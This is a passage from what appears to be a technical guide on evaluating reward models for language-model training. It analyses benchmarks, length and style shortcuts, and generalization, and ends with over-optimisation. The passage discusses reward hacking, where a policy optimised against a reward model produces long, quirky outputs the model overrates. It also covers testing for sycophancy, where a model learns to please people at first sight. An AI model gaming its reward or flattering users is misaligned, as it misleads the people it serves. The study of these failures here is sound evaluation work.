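Demographic labels are also poor substitutes for preferences. If 55% of people under 40 prefer an informal response and 55% of those over 40 prefer a formal one, someone who predicts a person's choice from age alone will be right only 55% of the time. A panel can match the census on age, sex and region and still contain too many people who enjoy using AI.

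A demographic label can also be a proxy for something else. In Community Alignment, for example, held-out performance was lower for less educated users, but this may have more to do with their late recruitment than with their education. Evaluators should therefore record things that may affect preferences more directly, such as a person's experience with AI, knowledge of the subject and reason for asking.

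### Expert review and second thoughts

A larger sample of the public doesn't replace expertise when a response can be factually wrong. The evaluator can give experts a random sample of the labelled pairs and enough time to check the facts, without showing them the labellers' choices or the reward model's scores. Having two experts judge each pair would show how often experts disagree.

In an invented example, labellers and medical experts judge the same 300 pairs. They agree on 210 pairs, and the reward model matches them on 160 of these. On the other 90, it matches the labellers 65 times and the experts 25 times. In total, it matches the labellers on 225 pairs (75%) and the experts on 185 (62%). The disputed pairs account for the whole difference, and reading them may reveal why both the labellers and the model erred.

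Experts have preferences as well as knowledge. A doctor may be right that one answer gives a safer dose, but has no special authority on whether a patient should like its tone. Asking experts about accuracy separately from overall preference helps distinguish their knowledge from their preferences.

The same calculation applies when people revise their judgements. People judge a set of pairs quickly, then judge them again after reading a fact-check or trying the advice, and the evaluator scores the reward model against both sets of answers. Another group should repeat its judgements without new information, since some of the changes will be ordinary inconsistency. To test for sycophancy, the evaluator could pair a flattering response with a candid one. If the model agrees with people's first choices on most of the pairs where they change their minds, it has probably learnt what pleases them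 at first sight.

Expert testers can help evaluators decide what to test. Their unease about the GPT-4o update was vague, and blocking every update that drew such a complaint would stop most releases. But an evaluator can respond to a complaint by building a targeted test like this one before release.

### Using opinion surveys as a test

Public opinion surveys already have large, carefully sampled panels, and a reward model can be compared with their answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) made this comparison for seven open reward models, using mainly OpinionQA. This dataset, built from Pew Research surveys of Americans, has 493 questions, with answers from 60 demographic groups.

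For each question $q$, a reward model scores every possible answer $c$. Elle turned the scores into a distribution of opinions,

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}},$$

and measured how far it was from each group's answers. For ordered answers, such as a scale from "not at all" to "very", the distance counts how much of the distribution would have to move and how many steps. Dividing by the largest possible distance and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match.

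Alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But when the groups were ranked by how well each model aligned with them, the order tended to be similar. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. For example, the models aligned better with people who earned less than \$30,000 than with people at the ideological extremes.

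Elle also reports that the models aligned best with people from the American South who had less formal education. The education finding is less certain, because the models' rankings of education groups had a correlation of only 0.42. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't reliably improve alignment with that group, so a developer can't assume that naming the intended audience will correct the mismatch.

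The method has a flaw that could produce some of these patterns by itself. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a yes-or-no question the same score, which the method converts to a 50/50 split. The model's alignment is then 0.9 with a group that splits 60/40 and 0.6 with a group that splits 90/10, even though its scores favour neither answer. If people at the ideological extremes answer more uniformly than others, models with small score gaps will show lower alignment with them for this reason.

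A related problem is that alignment depends on the scale of the scores. A gap of 0.4 between two answers becomes a 60/40 split, while a gap of 2 becomes 88/12. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five can therefore change its alignment a great deal without changing which answer scores higher.

Survey answers also differ from the responses a reward model normally judges. Someone who supports stricter gun laws may still want an assistant to explain both sides. Elle used only one question format in the main experiments. Most of the data was gathered in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently. The results are a reason to test accuracy by group on real response pairs, but they don't estimate that accuracy.

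### What PRISM and Community Alignment can test

PRISM comes closer to such a test. Its participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger wanted. PRISM also records their characteristics, such as age, education, employment, religion and region, which evaluators can use to calculate accuracy by group or reweight the results.

The same design makes groups hard to compare. If older participants ask more about health and younger ones more about work, a difference in accuracy may come from the topics. Each group's noise ceiling is also unknown, because participants do not rate the same responses.

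In Community Alignment, some users judged responses to the same prompts, so their judgements can be compared. All the responses came from one model, so differences between response models can't explain a gap between groups. However, the results may not carry over to other response models.

Neither dataset is a sample of a particular assistant's users. Weighting PRISM to match those users' ages and regions would help only if its participants want the same things as users of the same age and region. A small panel of actual users could check this by judging some of the same pairs.

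### Benchmarks built around different preferences

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether reward models can handle differences in preference, but neither samples a population. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 tasks. The responses differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that the response would suit best, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In one example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

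This design prevents a reward model from scoring above chance by preferring the same style for every prompt. Each response is the right answer to one of the four prompts and a wrong answer to the other three. A model that ignores the prompt and always prefers formal responses therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four responses 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that ranked the four responses directly, had the highest best-of-four accuracy at 49.27%, just ahead of the Skywork model at 49.16%. The Skywork model gave the same ranking for all three versions of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen.

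Zhou and Li conclude that a model with good pairwise accuracy isn't necessarily good at selecting among several responses. For the Skywork model, most of the difference between the two results comes from the format. The bell-curve calculation used earlier for *RewardBench 2* converts 70% pairwise accuracy to about 47% accuracy in picking the best of four, which is close to the actual result. The consistency score should also be interpreted with care, because a model that ignores the prompt would get 100%.

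RMGAP measures whether a reward model can follow a preference that the prompt makes clear. The prompts and responses are synthetic and in English, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the instances by hand. The labels come from how the data was built rather than from users' choices, so a score of 70% doesn't mean the model would satisfy 70% of people. A panel would have to judge the same pairs to find out how often people choose the intended response.

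*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 questions, one per user, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

In the main test, the reward models saw the question and the answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94% on questions about lifestyle and personal development. When it also received the user's history and list of points, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject. Adding the user's earlier questions to a reward model's input tended to reduce accuracy. It worked better to turn that history into a predicted list of points first.

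Without information about the user, a model should have trouble beating 50% if only personal taste separates the answers. Ma and colleagues explain the higher scores by an overlap between what individuals want and what most people find helpful. Their human ratings suggest that a reward model could also get many pairs right by picking the generally better answer. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, the chosen answers averaged 4.89 to 4.97, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. Raters also found the chosen answers more accurate and relevant.

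Five annotators rated the answers using each user's list, and the users never compared the answers themselves. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model can work out the list rather than whether the user would have been satisfied. Ma and colleagues also claim that benchmark scores predict the quality of policies that use the reward models. They tested this on only six reward models, and the rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. A random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

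RMGAP's design suggests a way to remove the difference in general quality. The evaluator could find two users who ask the same question but want different things, write an answer for each, and ask both users to choose. If each user prefers the answer written for them, a reward model given no information about the users will get exactly half of the choices right, and any accuracy above 50% must come from that information.

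## Testing on new subjects, new response models and altered responses

A reward model that predicts people's choices on one kind of response can fail on another, even if the same people judge both. A developer who trained a reward model on everyday questions may want to use it to score legal advice, or text from a new language model. Ordinary held-out comparisons can't show whether it will predict choices accurately in these cases, because they come from the same mixture of subjects and response models as the training data.

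### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a reward model scores 74% on its own test set and 61% on a public benchmark. The drop is worth investigating, but the benchmark has different subjects, response models, labellers and instructions, and any of these could account for the 13 points. Its labellers may also agree with each other less often, which would lower the score of even an ideal reward model.

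A matched test changes one property and keeps the others as they were in training:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | The subject of the prompts | Labellers, instructions, response models |
| New response model | The model that writes the responses | Source of prompts, labellers, instructions |
| Controlled edit | One property of a response | The prompt and the rest of the response |

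A new subject always changes the responses somewhat, since an answer about contract law needs different words and more caveats than one about bread. The first test therefore measures the combined effect of the new subject and the answers it usually gets.

For a new response model, the evaluator should report pairs in which it wrote both responses separately from pairs that compare it with a familiar model. In mixed pairs, a reward model can do well by giving higher scores to responses from whichever model people usually prefer. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ways of predicting labellers' choices, they took both summaries in each pair from the same policy, so that differences in quality between policies could not affect the result.

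Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, built a matched test of this kind. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4, and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs under the original procedure, so the prompts and the labeller stayed the same. The results apply to GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, but an evaluator could use the same design with human labellers.

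Even a matched test may be harder than the original test. To measure how much of a drop in score this explains, the evaluator can train a second reward model on the same amount of data of the new kind. If the first model scores 66% on legal questions and a second model trained on legal questions scores 67%, the first has lost only one point by not being trained on them. If the second scores 75%, the first has lost nine points.

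### From Reddit posts to news articles

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether reward models trained only on summaries of Reddit posts could judge summaries of news articles. Their larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news comparisons, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

Transfer looks nearly complete, but the agreement between labellers has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the true gap could be several points in either direction. The best possible accuracy on these comparisons is also different from the agreement rate, and by the earlier formula it lies between 67% and 79%.

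A much simpler rule also did nearly as well. Always choosing the longer summary matched the labellers 62.4% of the time:

| Agreement with a labeller | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

The paper's main text gives the smaller reward model's accuracy on news as 62.4%. The appendix lists 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for the length rule, so the figure in the main text is probably wrong.

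From Reddit to news, the larger reward model's accuracy fell by only three points, but its lead over the length rule fell from 13 points to four. This may be partly because length varied less on Reddit, where Stiennon and colleagues had kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

The appendix also reports that the reward model and the length rule chose the same summary 60.3% of the time on Reddit and 64.7% on news. If all these rates come from the same pairs, they imply that when the two disagreed, the reward model was right about 66% of the time on Reddit and 56% on news. The news figure is weak evidence that the model had learnt much about news summaries beyond their length.

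A longer summary can cover more, which labellers often want, so preferring longer summaries isn't a mistake in itself. The preference becomes a shortcut when the reward model scores the longer summary higher even though the shorter one is better. To detect this, the evaluator needs pairs in which someone has deliberately made the shorter summary better.

### Edits that should change the score

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. Other labellers, who didn't know which version had been edited, chose between the two. They preferred the edited summary 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time.

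When the edit made the summary shorter, though, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The appendix breaks the results down further, with slightly different figures:

| Effect of the edit | Reward model prefers it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Shorter summary | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The averages imply that only about 24% of the edits shortened the summary, so the reward model's weakness on those edits had little effect on its overall score. If half of the edits had shortened the summary, the reward model would have averaged 77.6% and people 82.4%, a gap of nearly five points instead of two. Always choosing the longer version would have scored about 76% on the actual edits.

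People also liked the shortening edits less than the others, by 12 points, possibly because some of those edits removed something useful. The reward model's preference fell by 23 points, about 11 more than people's did. An edit test therefore needs human judgements too, even though the person who made the edit has already said which version is better.

The similar averages also overstate how closely the reward model matched people's choices. On edits that lengthened the summary, the model and people chose the same version 80.2% of the time. They would have matched 80.3% of the time if each had preferred the edit at the same rate as before but chosen independently of the other. The reward model apparently couldn't predict which of these edits people would reject, although some of the rejections may have been noise.

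A second kind of edit deliberately damages a response, so that the label follows from how the pair was made. Stiennon and colleagues built several such tests:

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B model correct | 6.7B model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
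| Post title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both models were good at detecting who did what to whom, which simple measures of word overlap would miss. The data in the last row come from a forum where people share stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller model still preferred the version with the pointless question two times out of three there, perhaps because such questions belong in good summaries on advice forums. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake but was much worse at rejecting a repeated title. The models had learnt different shortcuts from the same comparisons, so an evaluator should repeat these tests on every new version of a reward model.

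Other edits should leave the ranking unchanged. The evaluator can paraphrase both responses, or put both into bullet points, and count how often the preferred response changes. A language model can produce thousands of these edits, but a person should check a sample, because a paraphrase may drop a condition or introduce an error. In that case, a change in the ranking would be correct.

### Finding length and style cues in a test set

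The news results show why every test set needs a length-only baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the longer response. A reward model's accuracy of 70% means much more if this baseline is 50% than if it is 68%. Always choosing the shorter response is an equally important baseline, since people in some datasets prefer shorter responses. On the four-response questions in *RewardBench 2*, choosing the longest should succeed about 25% of the time if length carries no information. If the rate is well above or below 25%, a reward model could gain points from length alone.

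Length is the easiest cue to measure, but an evaluator can test for several others at once with a small classifier. Its inputs should be features such as the number of headings, bullet points, bold phrases and exclamation marks, without the prompt or the words of the responses. The evaluator trains it on response pairs from some of the test prompts and tests it on pairs from the rest. If it picks the preferred response in 65% of those pairs, a reward model could also reach 65% without using the content of the answers. This result doesn't show whether a particular reward model relies on these features.

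To answer it, the evaluator can report accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. A more precise check uses all the pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues compared policies, they corrected for length with a logistic regression that included the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. An evaluator can adapt the method to reward scores:

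$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(a\,\big[r(A)-r(B)\big] + b\,\ln\frac{\text{length of }A}{\text{length of }B}\Big).$$

If $b$ is close to zero, length does not help predict people's choices once the scores are known. If $b$ is negative, people choose the longer response less often than the scores imply, so the reward model overvalues length. A positive $b$ means it undervalues length. The same regression works for headings, bullet points or any other feature the evaluator can count.

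Users care about length, so it's better to keep the natural mixture of pairs for estimating accuracy in use than to remove every pair with a length difference. A balanced set, in which the longer response wins half the time, can then be added. The length rule scores 50% on that set by construction.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The design of a reward model can also determine which changes it tolerates. The models described so far are explicit reward models, with an output layer that produces a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The result still contains an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely training has made a response:

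$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model after training and $\pi_0$ the model before it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made response A 20 times as likely and response B five times as likely, their implicit rewards are 0.30 and 0.16, so the model ranks A above B. Developers sometimes use this reward to label further comparisons, which saves them from training a separate reward model.

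Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out data from that dataset and on five others. On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit model did better in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it did better in more than 90%, and the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most, apparently relative to the explicit models.

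Those five datasets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests on the smallest language model. One was the test with new Llama responses to UltraFeedback prompts. In the other, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, using comparisons from the same labellers. The explicit model did better in both.

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. They found that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. The implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time,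 slightly more often than the explicit models, but never produced a correct route.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the difference to wording. An explicit model computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response and captures much of their meaning. If only the output layer changes in training, one small training step on a pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the score of another response $\bar y$ in proportion to

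$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation. The score rises if the new response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one, even if they have no words in common.

An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word in the response. Training makes each word of a preferred response more likely and the words that could have taken its place, including synonyms, less likely. It does the reverse for a rejected response. Paraphrasing can therefore lower the reward of a good response and raise the reward of a bad one.

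In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both types were perfect on new prompts with the same responses. On reworded responses, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

The results on ordinary preference data are less one-sided. Six language models trained on UltraFeedback gave these average accuracies:

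| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models did better on reworded responses, but they also lost more points (8.7 against 4.4), so this comparison alone doesn't show that implicit models are more sensitive to wording. On mathematics and code, the implicit models scored ten points higher than the explicit ones. They also scored higher there than on the dataset they had trained on, so the test sets must differ in difficulty or in the cues they contain.

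A second experiment gives stronger support to the explanation based on wording. After training on one set of mathematics comparisons, explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on held-out data from that set. On another mathematics set, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the second set as the same subject in different words, although two separately built datasets probably differ in other ways.

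Lin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit reward models generalise worse therefore holds for some changes but not others. Nobody has explained why implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. A developer choosing between the types should test them on the change they expect.

### How training comparisons connect to the test

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) addresses the more general question of which training comparisons contain the information a given test requires. The answer involves two quantities, margin and connectivity.

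The margin is the gap between the true scores of two responses. If the margin is 1.2 and the reward model's estimate of it is off by 0.5, the model still ranks the pair correctly. If the margin is 0.3, the same error could reverse the order. Test pairs with large margins are therefore easier to rank.

Connectivity is how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. Suppose the training data compare response A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D would change nothing in training, so we can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. A single comparison between B and C would link the two groups.

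Reward models can partly bridge such gaps because they read the text. If accuracy makes A better than B, it probably matters for C too. The definition from Pukdee and colleagues allows for this by considering every pair of scoring functions $f$ and $g$ that the reward model could learn:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\,[f-g]}.$$

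The numerator measures how much the two functions differ in the gaps they give to training pairs. The denominator measures how differently they score test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity $\lambda$ is the smallest possible ratio. If it's near zero, two functions can give training pairs almost identical gaps but disagree on the test responses, and we can't use the training data to choose between them.

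Together the two quantities give a lower limit on accuracy, here meaning agreement with the true ranking. For any gap $k$ above zero,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\text{true gap} \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $C$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The first term is the share of test pairs that are at least moderately clear. The second is a penalty for errors in the learned scores, and low connectivity increases it. In experiments on artificial data, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Raising it helped only when margins were already large enough.

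Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, trained a small output layer on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B model, and tested every version on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They calculated the margins from the learned scores because the true scores are unknown.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
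| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The last row gives the baseline needed for a test on new data. On identical test pairs, accuracy was 3.8 points lower after training on SHP than after training on UltraFeedback, and 8.2 points lower after training on HH-RLHF. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity concentrate on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general requests, so a lack of relevant comparisons could plausibly explain their lower accuracy.

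Margin and connectivity don't fully explain the order, though. HH-RLHF has a larger margin and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF, but its accuracy is 0.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Four datasets are also too few to show how much each quantity matters. The training labels come from different sources, such as people for HH-RLHF and GPT-4 for UltraFeedback, which could also affect accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people. It is safest to use connectivity as a warning before testing. If it is very low, the developer should collect comparisons closer to the intended use.

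### Testing where reward models disagree

The Skywork model that supplied those labels came last of ten in the Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, a test described in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The test uses the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, and a judge settles only those instead of labelling a fixed set.

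1. Collect a large pool of prompts without labels. Luo and colleagues drew theirs from six public benchmarks and rewrote them to reduce contamination.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts and generate five responses to each, using language models drawn from a pool of 20.
3. Score every response with all ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. For every two reward models, select the ten pairs of responses on which their score gaps differ most. Ten reward models form 45 such matches, which gives 450 pairs of responses.
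5. Ask the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which response in each pair is better. A reward model wins the point if it agrees with the judge and its opponent doesn't.
6. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the wins, this time with reward models in place of responses, and rank them by the result.

If the first reward model scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2 and the second scores them 0.3 and 0.7, the models' gaps are 0.7 and −0.4, and the discrepancy is $|0.7 - (-0.4)| = 1.1$. Any discrepancy above 1 means the two models prefer different responses, because no gap can exceed 1 in size after the rescaling.

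The method needs few labels, whereas labelling every possible pair of responses would have taken 10,000 judgements. The rankings changed little across five runs with new prompts and language models. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time. This suggests that most of these pairs were clear to people, even though reward models disagreed on them.

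An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters came first, agreeing with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed on 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on *RewardBench 2*. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust the newer model is.

Each agreement rate measures how a reward model did against the others in this test, and would change if stronger or weaker models took part. When two reward models prefer different responses, the judge has to side with exactly one of them, so their average is 50% however good they are. The ten agreement rates here average 49.9%. A score of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong about three quarters of ordinary pairs.

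Selecting pairs on which two models disagree also magnifies small differences between them. Suppose model A is right on 95% of 10,000 pairs and model B on 94%, and both are wrong on 400 of them. They disagree on 300 pairs, of which A gets 200 right and B 100, so their accuracy on the selected pairs is 67% and 33%, although it differs by only one point on the full set.

The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If model A gives one response an extremely low score, rescaling squeezes all its other scores together near the top. The largest discrepancies in a match with B will then mostly be pairs to which B gives widely separated scores. This compares B's most confident choices with less confident ones from A, which probably favours B. All three models from the Skywork V2 series finished in the bottom four, which could reflect a shared weakness or a similar spread of scores. Repeating the competition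 with ranks instead of rescaled scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

The selected pairs can also serve as training data. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of them and report that its *RewardBench 2* score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. But 56.8% is the plain average of the six category scores, and the same average after training is 58.0%, so the gain seems to be 1.2 points rather than 3.1. The model's score on Focus, the category for answers that miss the question, fell by more than five points.

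A small change to the method gives a score with a more familiar meaning. The evaluator draws disagreements at random instead of taking the most extreme ones, and also records how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of all pairs, and A is right on a share $w$ of those disagreements, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_A - \mathrm{acc}_B = d\,(2w - 1).$$

In the example, $d$ is 3% and $w$ is two thirds, which gives the one-point difference. People need to label only the 300 disagreements, not all 10,000 pairs, because pairs where the models agree add equally to both accuracies. The result gives the difference between the models but not the accuracy of either, so the evaluator still needs labels on a random sample of all pairs to estimate each model's accuracy.

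## Checking whether held-out accuracy survives optimisation

Developers usually build a reward model so that they can optimise a policy against it. Optimisation favours both good responses and ones the reward model overrates. A fixed held-out set contains few overrated responses, because nobody selected its responses based on the reward model's scores.

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model scores very highly. Only about 0.2% of ordinary test pairs include such a response, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But if a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the flaw. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to produce the flaw every time.

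### Equal accuracy, different choices

In an invented example, people rank 16 responses to one prompt from best to worst, which gives 120 pairs. Reward model A ranks the top ten correctly but reverses the order of the bottom six, so it gets the 15 pairs among those six wrong. Reward model B puts the worst response at the top but ranks the other 15 correctly, so it gets the 15 pairs that include the worst response wrong. Both models have an accuracy of 105/120, or 87.5%.

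Now give the best response 16 points, the next 15, and so on down to 1. A developer draws $n$ of the 16 at random and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The average quality of the chosen response is:

| Responses drawn | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

A's mistakes hardly matter, because they are all among bad responses, which the developer rarely keeps. B's single mistake matters more with every extra draw. With few draws, choosing B's highest-scoring response still improves quality, but with eight the result is worse than picking at random. This rise and fall in quality is a small example of over-optimisation, and the accuracy of 87.5% doesn't show it.

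An evaluator can compute such a curve without repeated sampling. If $N$ responses are sorted from the highest reward to the lowest, the response in position $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{N-i}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting each response's human rating by this probability gives the average quality at $n$. For B at $n = 4$, the worst response wins with probability $455/1{,}820 = 25\%$.

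This kind of best-of-n test uses the policy's own samples. *RewardBench 2* and RMB, a 2024 benchmark, also test reward models on choices among more than two responses, but those responses come from a fixed list. A fixed list can't include the odd responses that a particular policy will produce when optimised against a particular reward model.

### Early evidence of over-optimisation

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained several policies against one of their earlier reward models, varying the strength of the penalty that kept each policy near its starting point. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, until actual preference fell as predicted preference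 rose. Summaries from a heavily optimised policy were long, poor and full of quirks, although they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, the log ratio in the training penalty, over the policy's own responses. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

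Choosing the best of 16 samples gives a KL divergence of about 1.8, and choosing the best of 2,048 gives only 6.6, whereas the heavily optimised policy above had reached 250. Reinforcement learning can therefore move much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling, which stays close to it.

How far optimisation moves the policy doesn't by itself determine the damage, though. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further. A developer can therefore use best-of-n sampling to preview the effects of reinforcement learning with less compute, but only up to the rewards that best-of-n can reach.

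They also measured accuracy on pairs of summaries from their final policy, which they had not over-optimised. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers 62.3% of the time, down from 69.7% on pairs from the model before reinforcement learning. Here are the two sets of pairs side by side:

| Agreement with a labeller | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 60.4 ± 5.9% |
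| Larger reward model | 69.7 ± 1.1% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 67.5 ± 1.1% | 57.4 ± 2.0% |
| ROUGE | 56.9 ± 0.6% | 49.9 ± 2.1% |

ROUGE is an automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. After optimisation it did no better than tossing a coin.

The reward model's seven-point fall may not be damage from optimisation, because agreement between labellers also fell, by ten points with a standard error of about six. The optimised summaries may have been closer in quality, which would make any pair of them harder to judge. By the earlier formula, the noise ceiling after optimisation is between 60% and 73%, so the reward model's 62.3% could be close to the ceiling or well below it.

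Human labels are too expensive for mapping over-optimisation in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they described the change in the gold score by

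$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where they fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in training. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, to take invented values, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. More sampling makes the responses worse by the gold model's standard. The design measures how a proxy departs from its source of labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that the gold model makes as well.

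### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Testing whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy requires training many policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine popular reward models and one starting policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the policy for each of 8,000 prompts and scored them all with each reward model. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and another, from a randomly chosen rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, which collected 12,190 votes over six days.

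They also tested the reward models on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two kinds of held-out data. One consists of 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people. The other uses questions with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and tests whether the reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one.

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on checkable questions | Policy's Arena score |
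|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (starting policy)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
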